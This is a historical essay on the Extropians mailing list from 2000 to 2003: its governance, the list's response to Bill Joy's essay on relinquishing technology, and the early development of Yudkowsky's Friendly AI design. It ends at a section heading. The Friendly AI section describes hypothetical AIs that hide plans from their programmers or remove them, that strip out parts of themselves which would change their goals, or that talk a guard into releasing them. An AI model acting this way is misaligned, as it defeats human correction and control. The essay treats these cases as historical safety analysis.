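# The decline of the Extropians mailing list, 2000 to 2003

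## What the Extropians list was, and how it stood in early 2000

The Extropians list was an email forum about the future of technology and the human species. The Extropy Institute, a small Californian non-profit, ran it from 1991 until 2003, when extropy-chat replaced it on new software. Subscribers argued about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, digital money, societies without governments, and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Some of them went on to shape AI safety, cryptocurrency and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. In early 2000 the list was busy and open to anyone, and many members had been complaining about it for years. According to a common account, its traffic then collapsed with the dot-com bust.

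### The Institute and extropianism

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from England to California to take a doctorate, founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 with Tom Bell, who wrote under the name T.O. Morrow. Their journal, *Extropy*, was already two years old. *The Principles of Extropy*, by Cordeiro, a former director of the Institute, dates the email list to 1991 and the first conferences to 1992. *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) gives the Institute's aims as developing a philosophy for transhumanism, encouraging debate on improving the human condition, and building a culture of activists to take these ideas to the public. Vita-More, then the Institute's president, wrote the letter to announce that it was closing because the board thought its mission essentially complete.

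Bell settled on the word "extropy" in 1988 as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Cordeiro notes that the word had already appeared in academic books in 1967 and 1978. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The term is a metaphor, not a measurable quantity. Extropianism, More's version of transhumanism, is the view that people should use reason and technology to improve the human condition without fixed limits.

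Version 3.0 of the Principles, in force in early 2000, has seven headings, under which More asked extropians to seek endless progress, keep improving themselves, back their optimism with action, use technology intelligently, support an open society, run their own lives and prefer reason to dogma. In practice, extropians regarded ageing and death as problems to solve, welcomed alterations to their own bodies and minds, and distrusted central planning. For More, optimism meant acting to bring about a good future, in contrast to the faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials would deliver one. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but refused to stifle dangerous inventions. Bill Joy's essay on giving up certain technologies would soon challenge that position.

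Extropian politics had become a little less libertarian by then. An earlier version of the Principles had five headings, including "Spontaneous Order", a libertarian term for the order that arises in markets without anyone directing it. *Extropian Principles 3.0: Final (?) version now up* (More, 1998) replaced it with "Open Society", which is compatible with more kinds of government. Many subscribers still called themselves libertarians.

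A reporter for The Observer (1995) met a group of extropians in a Culver City apartment and described "computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists, and libertarians". The list's later reputation rests on a few of its members. Robin Hanson, an economist, developed the idea of using betting markets to make forecasts and guide policy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence*. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on human enhancement and the long-term future, joined him at the institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was twenty in early 2000, helped found the field of AI safety. Julian Assange, who read more than he posted, started WikiLeaks.

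Another group on the list was the cryptographers. Hal Finney helped to develop the encryption program PGP and received the first Bitcoin transaction. Before Bitcoin existed, Wei Dai proposed b-money and Nick Szabo proposed bit gold, both forms of electronic cash. Giulio Prisco, a subscriber since the 1990s, wrote about them for CryptoCoinsNews in *The Extropian Roots of Bitcoin* (2014), which described the list as a place where such ideas developed early. Bell, writing as Morrow (1999), pointed out in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?* that many of the list's big names were unknown outside the circle when they joined, and that plenty of other early subscribers never became famous.

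### How the list worked, and what survives of it

Subscribers to the Extropians list sent messages to a single address, and a program on the server sent a copy to everyone on the list. From 1996 that program was Majordomo, which was free and let people join or leave the list by emailing it a one-line command. Nobody read messages before they went out. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, the list manager, David McFadzean (1996), told newcomers that the software also altered each message so that replies went to the whole list by default. Anyone who wanted to answer one person had to type in that person's address. A quarrel between two subscribers therefore went to everyone unless one of them moved it elsewhere.

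The list had no moderator, so its rules could be enforced only after an offending message had reached everyone. In keeping with its members' politics, it also had a private legal code. In 1996 the list administrator acted as judge and a second person heard appeals. The welcome message that McFadzean posted asked subscribers to mark the subject line with a tag such as "PHIL:" or "SCI:", to avoid "me-too" replies, and not to answer an insult in public, even to set the record straight. It also discouraged debate about the basics. Someone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. Two years later Greg Burch (1998), a lawyer and director of the Institute, set out new rules in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*. He described the Institute as the list's owner, free to expel anyone without notice, though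 it would normally try to settle a complaint privately first and allow an appeal to a panel of ordinary members.

The founders had designed the list to be more private. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, recalled that Perry Metzger, a programmer, started it and soon handed it over. Finney joined in August 1991. For its first years the list was open only to Institute members and other paying subscribers. Most of them knew one another, and they needed an author's permission to pass a message on. One reason for the privacy was to let people speak without worrying that their employers would find out. The list then dropped the fee and the secrecy and moved to Majordomo. Burch, writing from memory, dated the change to a little over three years before August 1998, but More described it as recent news in messages from August 1996, which are better evidence because he wrote them at the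 time.

The public record starts with that change. In early August 1996 More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, wrote that a web archive had begun "just a couple of weeks ago" and that none existed for the first five years. Yudkowsky learned of the gap in June 1999 and compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, because he had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed that at least two other people had too. The early messages may therefore have survived, but publishing them would have meant asking many people for permission, as the subscriber Tim Freeman (1996) had already noted in *History/archive of list*. In 2006 Finney still described much of that discussion as lost.

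The list's public archive begins in July 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy, gives the archive's size as about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors. Claims about the list before July 1996 rest on memory and on the few messages forwarded elsewhere.

### What list members meant by the Singularity

The list's vocabulary included the term "Singularity", which More credited to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. More's glossary (2001), updated from a compilation from the early 1990s, defines it as a point or short period in which humanity's "self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of what lies beyond it. Subscribers disagreed about both the speed of the change and how far ahead people can see.

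In September 1998, Hanson tried to clarify the idea of the singularity by getting the list to debate Vinge's version with Vinge himself. The posts survive as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Vinge reduced his case to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would be harder to understand than any past advance. Finney questioned the second claim. He wrote that people like to say posthumans will be as far above humans as humans are above insects, but that a butterfly that avoids large animals has a good enough model of humans for its own purposes. Humans might likewise predict some of what posthumans do without understanding their thoughts.

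Hanson questioned whether faster processors bring faster progress. He asked why growth had accelerated over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and why a century of ever faster computers had done so little to raise growth. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that their total power would overtake that of human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy would double perhaps every two years, which would be extraordinary but might fall short of the explosion Vinge had in mind.

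Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very fast takeoff from networks of many small distributed systems. The second most likely, in his view, was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to master the complexity of their own software. Hanson then gave up, having concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow once superhuman minds arrived. His complaint was fair, because many people on the list saw a great and rapid change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. They shared only a loose sense of the word, as the expected point at which smarter-than-human minds make change too fast or too strange to predict.

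### Old complaints, and the plan to split the list

People stayed for exchanges like that one, but they complained about the rest of the traffic almost from the list's beginning. Tim May, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, was one of the heaviest posters on the Extropians list in 1993, when it carried more daily traffic than Cypherpunks. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) recalled that worries about "noise" late that year led to ratings for posters and individual posts, and to attempts at a quota on how many messages one person could write. He judged that all of these measures failed and did more harm than the noise. He and Metzger had both left by early 1994.

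May had left the list and disliked control in general, so his verdict on the remedies deserves some skepticism. But traffic did slump afterwards. The list's own statistics, which James Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, show 24 messages in the latest reporting period, about three a day. By January 1996, May had heard secondhand that traffic was below one message a day. He concluded that readers can filter a noisy list but that it is far harder to bring a quiet one back to critical mass, a lesson that also applies to the list's later history.

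The Extropians list came back after it dropped its fee and opened to the public. But the change also let in people who knew neither the founders nor the background reading, and More spent the next few years looking for a way to keep the forum both public and good. In December 1997 he suggested allowing only Institute members to post, then suggested a separate members' list instead. On 29 May 1998 he announced that the list would split in two (More 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists*). Extropians-Open would continue the existing list and let everyone, including opponents, discuss any topic, even "the basics". Extropians-Select would admit paying members of the Institute to discuss ideas in depth and plan how to put extropian ideas into practice.

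Four days later he described a further layer, NodeNet, which would be a set of lists on single subjects such as nanotechnology, law or life extension. A "NodeMaster" would choose who could post to each list, and everyone else could read it. More (1998), in *New lists: NodeNet*, admitted that little had come of the idea for lack of volunteers. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, had meanwhile set up an invitation-only Polymath list with Hanson's help. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Polymath List*, reported that about half of the people he first invited did not join.

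The split does not seem to have lasted. Burch's rules of August 1998 cover a single Extropians list and mention neither Open nor Select. In June 1999 More (1999) also wrote about one main list in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*. He still recommended NodeNet as something to build and did not mention Select. These omissions don't prove that Select had closed, and a members' list could have continued out of view. But the split had plainly not done what he wanted, because in the same message he suggested shutting the main list down while the Institute reconsidered its purpose. He disliked people seeing the list as the Institute's principal forum when it fell short of the quality and civility he wanted.

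A few subscribers had posted so heavily about gun rights that Burch declared the subject off-topic for two weeks from 12 June 1999, with a three-month suspension for anyone who raised it. Enforcing the ban took him days of consultation because he thought libertarians who owned a forum owed its users due process. Yudkowsky (1999) supported the ban in *Re: META: List discipline*. He argued that transhumanist ideas were becoming half respectable, so more people were finding the list without knowing its core concepts, and that it would stay interesting only if someone enforced a limit on arguing the fundamentals with them. The 1996 welcome message had contained a request for the same restraint.

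Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had started a restricted list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gave three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His next list, SL4, opened in February 2000 and lasted longer.

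Longer-standing members were less alarmed. In *Re: META: The List*, Sandberg (1999), who had joined in about 1992, vaguely remembered fierce debates from those days about guns, libertarian principles and how to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. "Some things never change," he wrote, and added that the list had taught him more than most university courses. Bell warned against nostalgia for a golden age. He recalled that the early list had also suffered from argumentative and ill-informed subscribers, at least one of whom apparently came back under a series of pseudonyms after being expelled. Both men were fond of the list and relying on memory, but May, who had no such loyalty, remembered the early 1990s in much the same way.

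On 5 February 2000 Assange (2000) asked whether the list had a moderated or filtered version, without the "area 51 debutantes" and the do-it-yourself guides to genital surgery. His message is number 52,191 in the archive's running count. *Deep Anarchy List* (Mann 2000), in which Frederick Mann announced another offshoot, for anarchists, on 24 February, is number 53,451. If the numbering has no large gaps, subscribers sent 1,260 messages in a little over nineteen days, or about 65 a day, roughly twenty times the rate of June 1994.

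## The list answers Bill Joy, 2000

In March 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) thought that technologies the Extropians list had been discussing for years might destroy the human species. He proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In his Principles, More had called for caution in developing powerful technologies, but Joy thought caution would not be enough.

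### Joy's argument

Joy, who had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, assumed until 1998 that intelligent robots belonged to science fiction. That autumn, in a hotel bar, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed him, and so did news that electronic parts made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000.

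Joy's argument starts from self-replication. Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic robot can keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it. In the extreme case, known as "gray goo", self-copying machines would spread until they had destroyed the rest of life.

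Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" who could cause such harm. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

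This argument doesn't depend on malevolent machines or on any given person being likely to attack. If a million people could each release a self-copying weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year would be about 63 percent. Joy didn't make this calculation, but it shows why he worried more about how many people would have the knowledge than about how wicked most of them were.

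Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation*, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system can attack the body, and that defences against all three technologies would take too long to build or be as dangerous as the threat. The other alternative was to settle space, but that would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them.

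The remaining option was relinquishment, which Joy modeled on the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed that decision. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it. He admitted that the same research could serve commerce or war, and that inspections would reduce people's privacy somewhat.

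The essay is weakest on what to ban and when the danger would arrive. Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. Genetic engineering already existed, but self-copying nanomachines did not. He expected the breakthrough that would make them possible within twenty years, largely because of progress in molecular electronics, but making a circuit from molecules is much easier than making a machine that builds copies of itself.

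### The first two days on the list

The *Washington Post* reported on the essay on Sunday 12 March, and the first substantial messages to the Extropians list followed on Monday. M. E. Smith, who read the archives without subscribing, wrote in to ask why nobody had reacted. Smith had expected a shallow magazine piece but found it "very thoughtful, informed, cautionary" and also "quite anti-extropian" (Smith 2000, *The Future Doesn't Need Us*). Smith predicted that an overwhelming majority of people would side with Joy once they understood the issues.

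A reply that afternoon said most members had not yet had a chance to read the essay. The archived copy lacks its author's name, but it quotes Smith in the same format Finney used the next day, so Finney probably wrote it. The writer distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it", meaning people biologically and mentally like those of the past, from the end of all minds that resemble ours. He said Extropians would oppose gray goo or a man-made plague as firmly as anyone, but that they accepted that people might change a great deal within a century and even cease to be biological. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further, and regarded intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", whose succession would be no more tragic than that of ordinary children.

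The distinction was a good one, because Joy had combined two fears. One was that a weapon or an accident would kill everyone, and the other was that people would turn themselves into something no longer human. Extropians could reject the second fear and still share the first. Moravec's comparison is less convincing, because children normally succeed their parents without killing them.

Late on Monday, John Clark started the thread where most of the argument took place. *Luddites are everywhere!* (Clark, 2000) called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff", and Clark found it sad that such views had reached the heart of Silicon Valley. Mike Lorrey suggested in a single line that Joy must be getting senile. Max More had not read the essay yet, but he belonged to a private *Wired* email list that included Joy and offered to pass on members' questions.

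Finney had read Joy's article, and early on Tuesday he posted the fullest critique of the week. He called the article a one-sided polemic in a calm style. He objected that Joy had said nothing about the poor people who would suffer and die if economic growth stopped, or about the dangers of universal monitoring. He also compared Joy to people who had argued that only the stakes of the Year 2000 computer bug mattered, not the odds. Finney admitted that he had been fooled about the bug too, and concluded that people must weigh the odds as well as the stakes.

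Finney was right that Joy never considered what would be lost by stopping. He was a little unfair about the odds, since Joy had cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of extinction, though without defending it. Finney's answer to Moravec, who thought that robots would price humans out of existence, was also incomplete. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone worse at every task can gain from trade by specialising, but the principle doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on.

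Hanson called the essay a sermon that would not persuade academics but might well influence other people. He thought Joy's deepest fear was that his descendants would be unlike him, and he compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who forgets how odd his own generation would have looked to its ancestors. This is a fair reply to Joy's worry about people choosing to become more robotic, but it does not address his worry about plagues, which nobody would choose.

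Ken Clements, who had just finished reading Joy's essay, expected it to be "a watershed event". He admired it and thought its main effect would be to convince the public that nanotechnology and machine intelligence were coming. But he did not want to relinquish anything. He wrote that species come and go, and that nobody was in control of technology anyway.

A member posting as Zero Powers came closest to agreeing with Joy that week. Powers considered himself as keen on far-out technology as anyone on the list, but he doubted that Drexler's shields would work and wanted much more debate first. Kurzweil seemed to put the chance of avoiding extinction at about even, and Powers did not want to take that risk.

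Robert Bradbury, who worked on extending the human lifespan, told him that Kurzweil was a pessimist and that the chance of survival was more like 80 to 90 percent. This was a large concession, because it left a 10 to 20 percent risk of extinction. Bradbury worried most about self-evolving AI with no moral code. To prevent accidents, he cited a draft policy from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, under which nobody should build machines able to copy themselves in the wild. He thought terrorism would mostly fade once technology had met everyone's needs, but that would still leave the few dangerous men Joy's argument required.

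### From the radio debate to More's reply

Kurzweil and Joy debated on National Public Radio on Friday, 17 March. The day before, in *Luddites*, Bradbury (2000) posted parts of his letter to the station, in which he called going slow a death sentence for millions of people. He proposed safety rules like those biologists agreed at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s, expert review of risky projects, and open designs that many people could check for flaws. He also argued that people would need the new technologies to defend themselves if a hostile AI appeared.

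Yudkowsky (2000) also argued against a ban in *Questions for Kurzweil and Joy*, writing that history suggests the most a country can promise is not to develop a technology first. He added that government controls might slow protective civilian uses more than military ones. After the broadcast, Powers lost patience with Joy. Powers now thought stopping development was impossible, and he wanted research groups to coordinate and share information so that none gained an insurmountable lead.

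More's own answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May. More began by accusing Joy of ignoring the people who had studied these dangers for years. He wrote that Joy had attended a Foresight conference in 1989 but otherwise showed no sign of having read or heard them, and gave Foresight no credit.

Joy's text contradicts most of this. He had reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers of nanotechnology and judged some of the proposed safeguards naive. He also explained why Drexler had founded Foresight and cited a paper on regulation from its website. More said that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of gradually merging with machines, but Joy did, and he doubted that the result would still be human. More also got the hotel-bar conversation wrong, putting Moravec in Searle's place. More was right that Joy had overlooked the extropians'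 own writing, including their warnings about unfriendly AI.

More then argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, medicine and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than the technologies in question. If only responsible countries stopped, the most dangerous knowledge would pass to the least responsible. He accepted narrower limits of a kind Kurzweil had suggested, such as nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but he expected reckless developers to ignore them. He concluded that open societies should move faster and concentrate on defences.

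This was the best part of the reply. Joy had conceded that verification would be difficult, but he offered no plan for a country that refused inspection or cheated. His favourite precedent, the 1972 convention against biological weapons, supports More, although neither man made the point. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret programme to make the weapons it banned.

But the difficulty of enforcing a ban doesn't affect how large the danger is. If Joy was right about the threat and More was right about enforcement, the world was in more trouble than either supposed, unless defences could keep pace. Joy had given reasons to think they could not, and More did not answer them. More also declined to discuss genetic engineering, which he considered an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and AI, even though it was the field where self-copying weapons needed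 the least new science. Staying ahead of rival states also does little to stop a lone attacker, unless the lead yields something like a vaccine.

Finally, More claimed that relinquishment was unethical because it would delay cures. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity" that people tolerated because it happened one person at a time. He had found a real gap in Joy's argument, which mentioned the medical benefits but didn't count the lives that would be lost to a halt. Joy seems to have accepted that loss. According to a *Mercury News* report that Al Billings posted to the list in February 2001, Joy suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child with incurable cancer.

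The deaths that delay would cause do not settle whether relinquishment is wrong. Just over fifty million people died in 2000, less than one percent of the world's population. Even if the new technologies could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved more lives than it lost. More's ethical case therefore depended on his factual claim that relinquishment would not reduce the risk. He tried to avoid this by adding that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate", so relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve the odds. An extropian could accept the risk for himself on those grounds, but they are a poor reason for exposing everyone else to it.

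On 18 May the Institute sent the reply to the media, and More posted the press release to the list with an apology for its format. *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000) began, "Bill Joy would have us give up our future," and named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More among the other critics. The release left out More's admission that extropians still had work to do on the danger of runaway AI.

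### Agreement about the danger

Several members still argued that Joy had described the problem correctly. In February 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and his remedies unworkable. That April Eugene Leitl, writing from Munich, called Joy "right on the money" about AI and asked researchers to hold back until people were ready. Leitl argued that hardware was improving much faster than software, which left computing capacity unused. If someone used all that capacity to evolve programs by a Darwinian process, the result could spread through the network and kill people as a side effect. He thought it safer to wait for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, so that people could keep up with the machines. But he expected uploading to be harder than AI, and he feared that the first people uploaded might not wait for the rest.

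Yudkowsky answered that people could not remove such risks entirely and could only choose the smallest. He imagined a policy with a 1 percent chance of complete safety and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk of disaster. That is much worse than accepting a 20 percent risk, but he thought Joy was unable to tolerate any risk and would therefore prefer it. The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky had made up the percentages, and he and Leitl disagreed about the real ones. Yudkowsky planned to build a safe AI before anyone built dangerous nanotechnology. He has since moved much closer to Joy's position. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a debate in which More still based his argument on deaths from ageing, while Yudkowsky wanted a treaty against superintelligence that the United States and China would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

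Another subscriber, Bostrom, studied the dangers more systematically. In May 2001 he announced to the list a paper on how humanity might go extinct (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). Nanotechnology and machine intelligence were among the main dangers it covered.

Others worried more about public opinion. In February 2001 Samantha Atkins warned that Joy was winning people over through fear, and an anonymous contributor urged extropians to use fear too, with the slogan "Luddites = Death". In June Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition. Angelica (2001) reported in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* that it aimed to organise opposition to people who wanted to block new technologies.

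The Proactionary Principle, which More drafted after an Institute summit in 2004, reused his argument about the losses caused by delay. He wrote it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm even before they have proof. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) quotes his demand that anyone proposing a restriction count both its direct costs and the opportunities it would sacrifice. When the Institute closed in 2006, its farewell letter, *Next Steps*, ranked the principle first among the ideas for others to carry forward.

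## Friendly AI on the Extropians list and on SL4, 2000 to 2003

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for the safe AI he planned to build, whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself. He developed the idea in public on the Extropians list, on his own SL4 list, and at his Singularity Institute.

### Two new lists and an institute

Yudkowsky announced his Singularitarians list on 5 April 1999, saying it would open on 11 April. Its charter gave the launch date as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats that date, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday. He called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one. He kept ethics, philosophy and general debate about the future off the new list, and told people who wanted a long argument to have it on the Extropians list.

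SL4's first message appeared on 6 February 2000. The name refers to level four, the highest on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without shock. According to a participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, SL4 "split off from extropians" so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. Unlike the Extropians list, SL4 had a moderator. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said it preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics.

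On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to Timelines, the institute's stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

### Would a smarter machine be good anyway?

Yudkowsky had only recently decided that an AI needed to be made friendly. In December 1998 he and Bostrom argued on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligent machine would behave well without help. Bostrom thought it would understand human morality but might not care about it, so he wanted its builders to give it a strong desire to follow a moral system that placed great value on human survival (Bostrom 1998).

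Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He expected builders to get the values wrong, and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" keeping people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers to moral questions, whatever they were, and thought it would be immoral to guarantee that it would be kind to humans. Bostrom answered that people want to survive and should not have to engineer their own martyrdom. As a safeguard, he suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision.

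Yudkowsky was right to warn about badly written rules, but his own plan was still open to Bostrom's objection that a machine might find the correct answer to a moral question and have no motive to act on it. Leitl also attacked the hope that intelligence would make a machine friendly, pointing out in September 2000 that humans are intelligent and are also the planet's biggest predators. J. R. Molloy replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) that sanity mattered more than raw IQ, which concedes that intelligence alone is not enough.

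On 6 November 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He was now writing a section on Friendly AI for his AI manual, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Argument on the list had prompted it. On 14 September, in a reply to Samantha Atkins, he wrote that he had "been convinced of one thing", which was that he had to drop his other work and write about Friendly AI.

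### The 2001 design

The section took eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the manual. Yudkowsky posted the section's full table of contents to the Extropians list on 18 April 2001 and asked for comments (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001). Version 1.0 followed on 15 June as a separate work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out to describe the mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would differ from a human's.

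The design arranges an AI's goals in a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top. The AI pursues this top goal, or supergoal, for its own sake and values everything else, including its own survival, only as a means. It might want electricity to run a laboratory, the laboratory to find a cure, and the cure because people would be better off. If the laboratory proved useless, the AI would no longer have that reason to want the electricity. Yudkowsky used "subgoal stomp" for a failure in which a means defeats the end it was meant to serve, as when an AI harms people to be free to help them.

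The more original part of the design is where the top goal comes from. In an ordinary program, the goal is whatever the programmers typed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what they typed as its current best estimate of something outside its code, much as an astronomer's figure for a planet's mass is an estimate of the real mass. The AI would then treat what the programmers say as evidence about the right goal and weigh it by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

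Suppose that the AI is thinking of damming a river and is 90 percent confident that the dam would be Friendly. It estimates that a programmer would object to a good plan 10 percent of the time, through some misunderstanding, and to a bad plan 80 percent of the time. A programmer objects. The AI's confidence becomes:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17 ≈ 0.53

If a good dam gains 10 units of value and a bad one loses 50, the plan's expected value falls from +4 before the objection to about −18 after it, so the AI stops. A second objection from someone who reached it independently would lower the AI's confidence in the plan to 12 percent.

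Now suppose an AI has the fixed goal of generating as much electricity as possible, and expects the dam to add 100 megawatts. The programmer's objection contains no information about rivers or turbines, so the estimate stays at 100 and the AI still favours the dam. The objection matters to it only as a sign that the programmers might interfere, which is a reason to hide the plan or remove them. *Re: FAI and SSSM*, a post to SL4 in December 2002, extended this reasoning, arguing that such a system would protect its present goals by removing any part of itself that changed them.

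Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had raised a similar danger in 2000. Yudkowsky reported to the Extropians list that October that Minsky had suggested an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky dismissed Minsky and called the example a mere "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal defeats the higher goal it is meant to serve. But if solving the conjecture is the AI's top goal, killing everyone doesn't defeat any higher goal. Minsky had described what happens when the top goal is wrong, which was the problem Yudkowsky's design was meant to solve.

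The result in the dam example depends on the figures of 10 and 80 percent. An AI that thought its programmers equally likely to object to good and bad plans would stay at 90 percent and build the dam. An AI that had already foreseen the objection and allowed for it would do the same. The design makes an AI open to correction only while it believes its programmers know something it does not.

Because Yudkowsky no longer relied on an objective morality, he also had to explain what the programmers' statements were evidence of. He proposed that the AI should work back from the programmers' decisions to the way of thinking that had produced them, and keep only what was not peculiar to those programmers. If it later found that one of its goals had come from a typing error, it would treat the goal as a mistake and not as part of itself. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, posted to SL4 in June 2002, Yudkowsky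 wrote that the question behind the whole design was "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?"

The contents list also includes practical safeguards, such as a "flight recorder" to log the AI's development and a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would hold back its own improvement until its Friendliness had caught up.

### Could a self-rewriting AI keep its goals?

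The Extropians list had debated much of this in September 2000, before the design was written. Yudkowsky had suggested that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence might as well do what people ask, for lack of anything better to do. On 5 September Finney answered that an AI could not choose its own goals, because it would already need a goal to rank the options. Someone would have to design the goals in while the machine was still a simple coding aid, and he did not see what could replace them once the designers gave up control. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" His reply answers the worry that an AI would spontaneously turn against its makers, but leaves open whether the goals they designed would survive.

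Lorrey trusted in oversight and thought people could shut down an AI that went wrong. Yudkowsky replied the same day that nobody could "put down" a superintelligence like a wounded pet, and that its builders had to get it right the first time. (He made a similar point in 2002 through role-plays in which he acted as a confined AI and persuaded the person guarding it to let him out.) Lorrey then asked about mistakes the AI might make when it reprogrammed itself. Yudkowsky said that a smart enough AI would make none, and that a less intelligent one should realise its limits and help add safeguards. He left out the dangerous case in between, an AI able to rewrite itself but not to notice its mistakes.

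Yudkowsky had written that he trusted the plan because the AI's goal system would resemble his own, which had already survived a change of moral theory. On 16 September Samantha Atkins replied that he had all kinds of internal machinery that an AI would lack, so he could infer little from his "journey in morality space" about where an AI would end up. Three days later, in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, she joined his argument with Leitl, who had demanded to know how anyone could predict how such a machine would grow. Yudkowsky said he did not need to predict this, because it was enough to build the AI in the middle of "friendly space", the range of possible minds that count as friendly. Atkins answered that he had not shown where that space was or how to keep an AI inside it.

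In a post of 30 September, another subscriber, whose name is missing from the archived copy, thought "friendly" was too vague a word for an AI's top goal. An AI could make people happy by putting tiny machines in their heads, or it could give them real challenges at which some would fail. People disagree about which is better, and the word "friendly" doesn't specify which the AI should do.

The 2001 design partly answers these critics. An AI judges any change to itself by its current goals, so it would reject one that it expected to make it less Friendly. And because its goal is an estimate, it can accept a correction without treating it as the loss of its goal. But the AI still has to predict how a smarter version of itself will behave, which Leitl had said nobody could do.

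### One machine in charge

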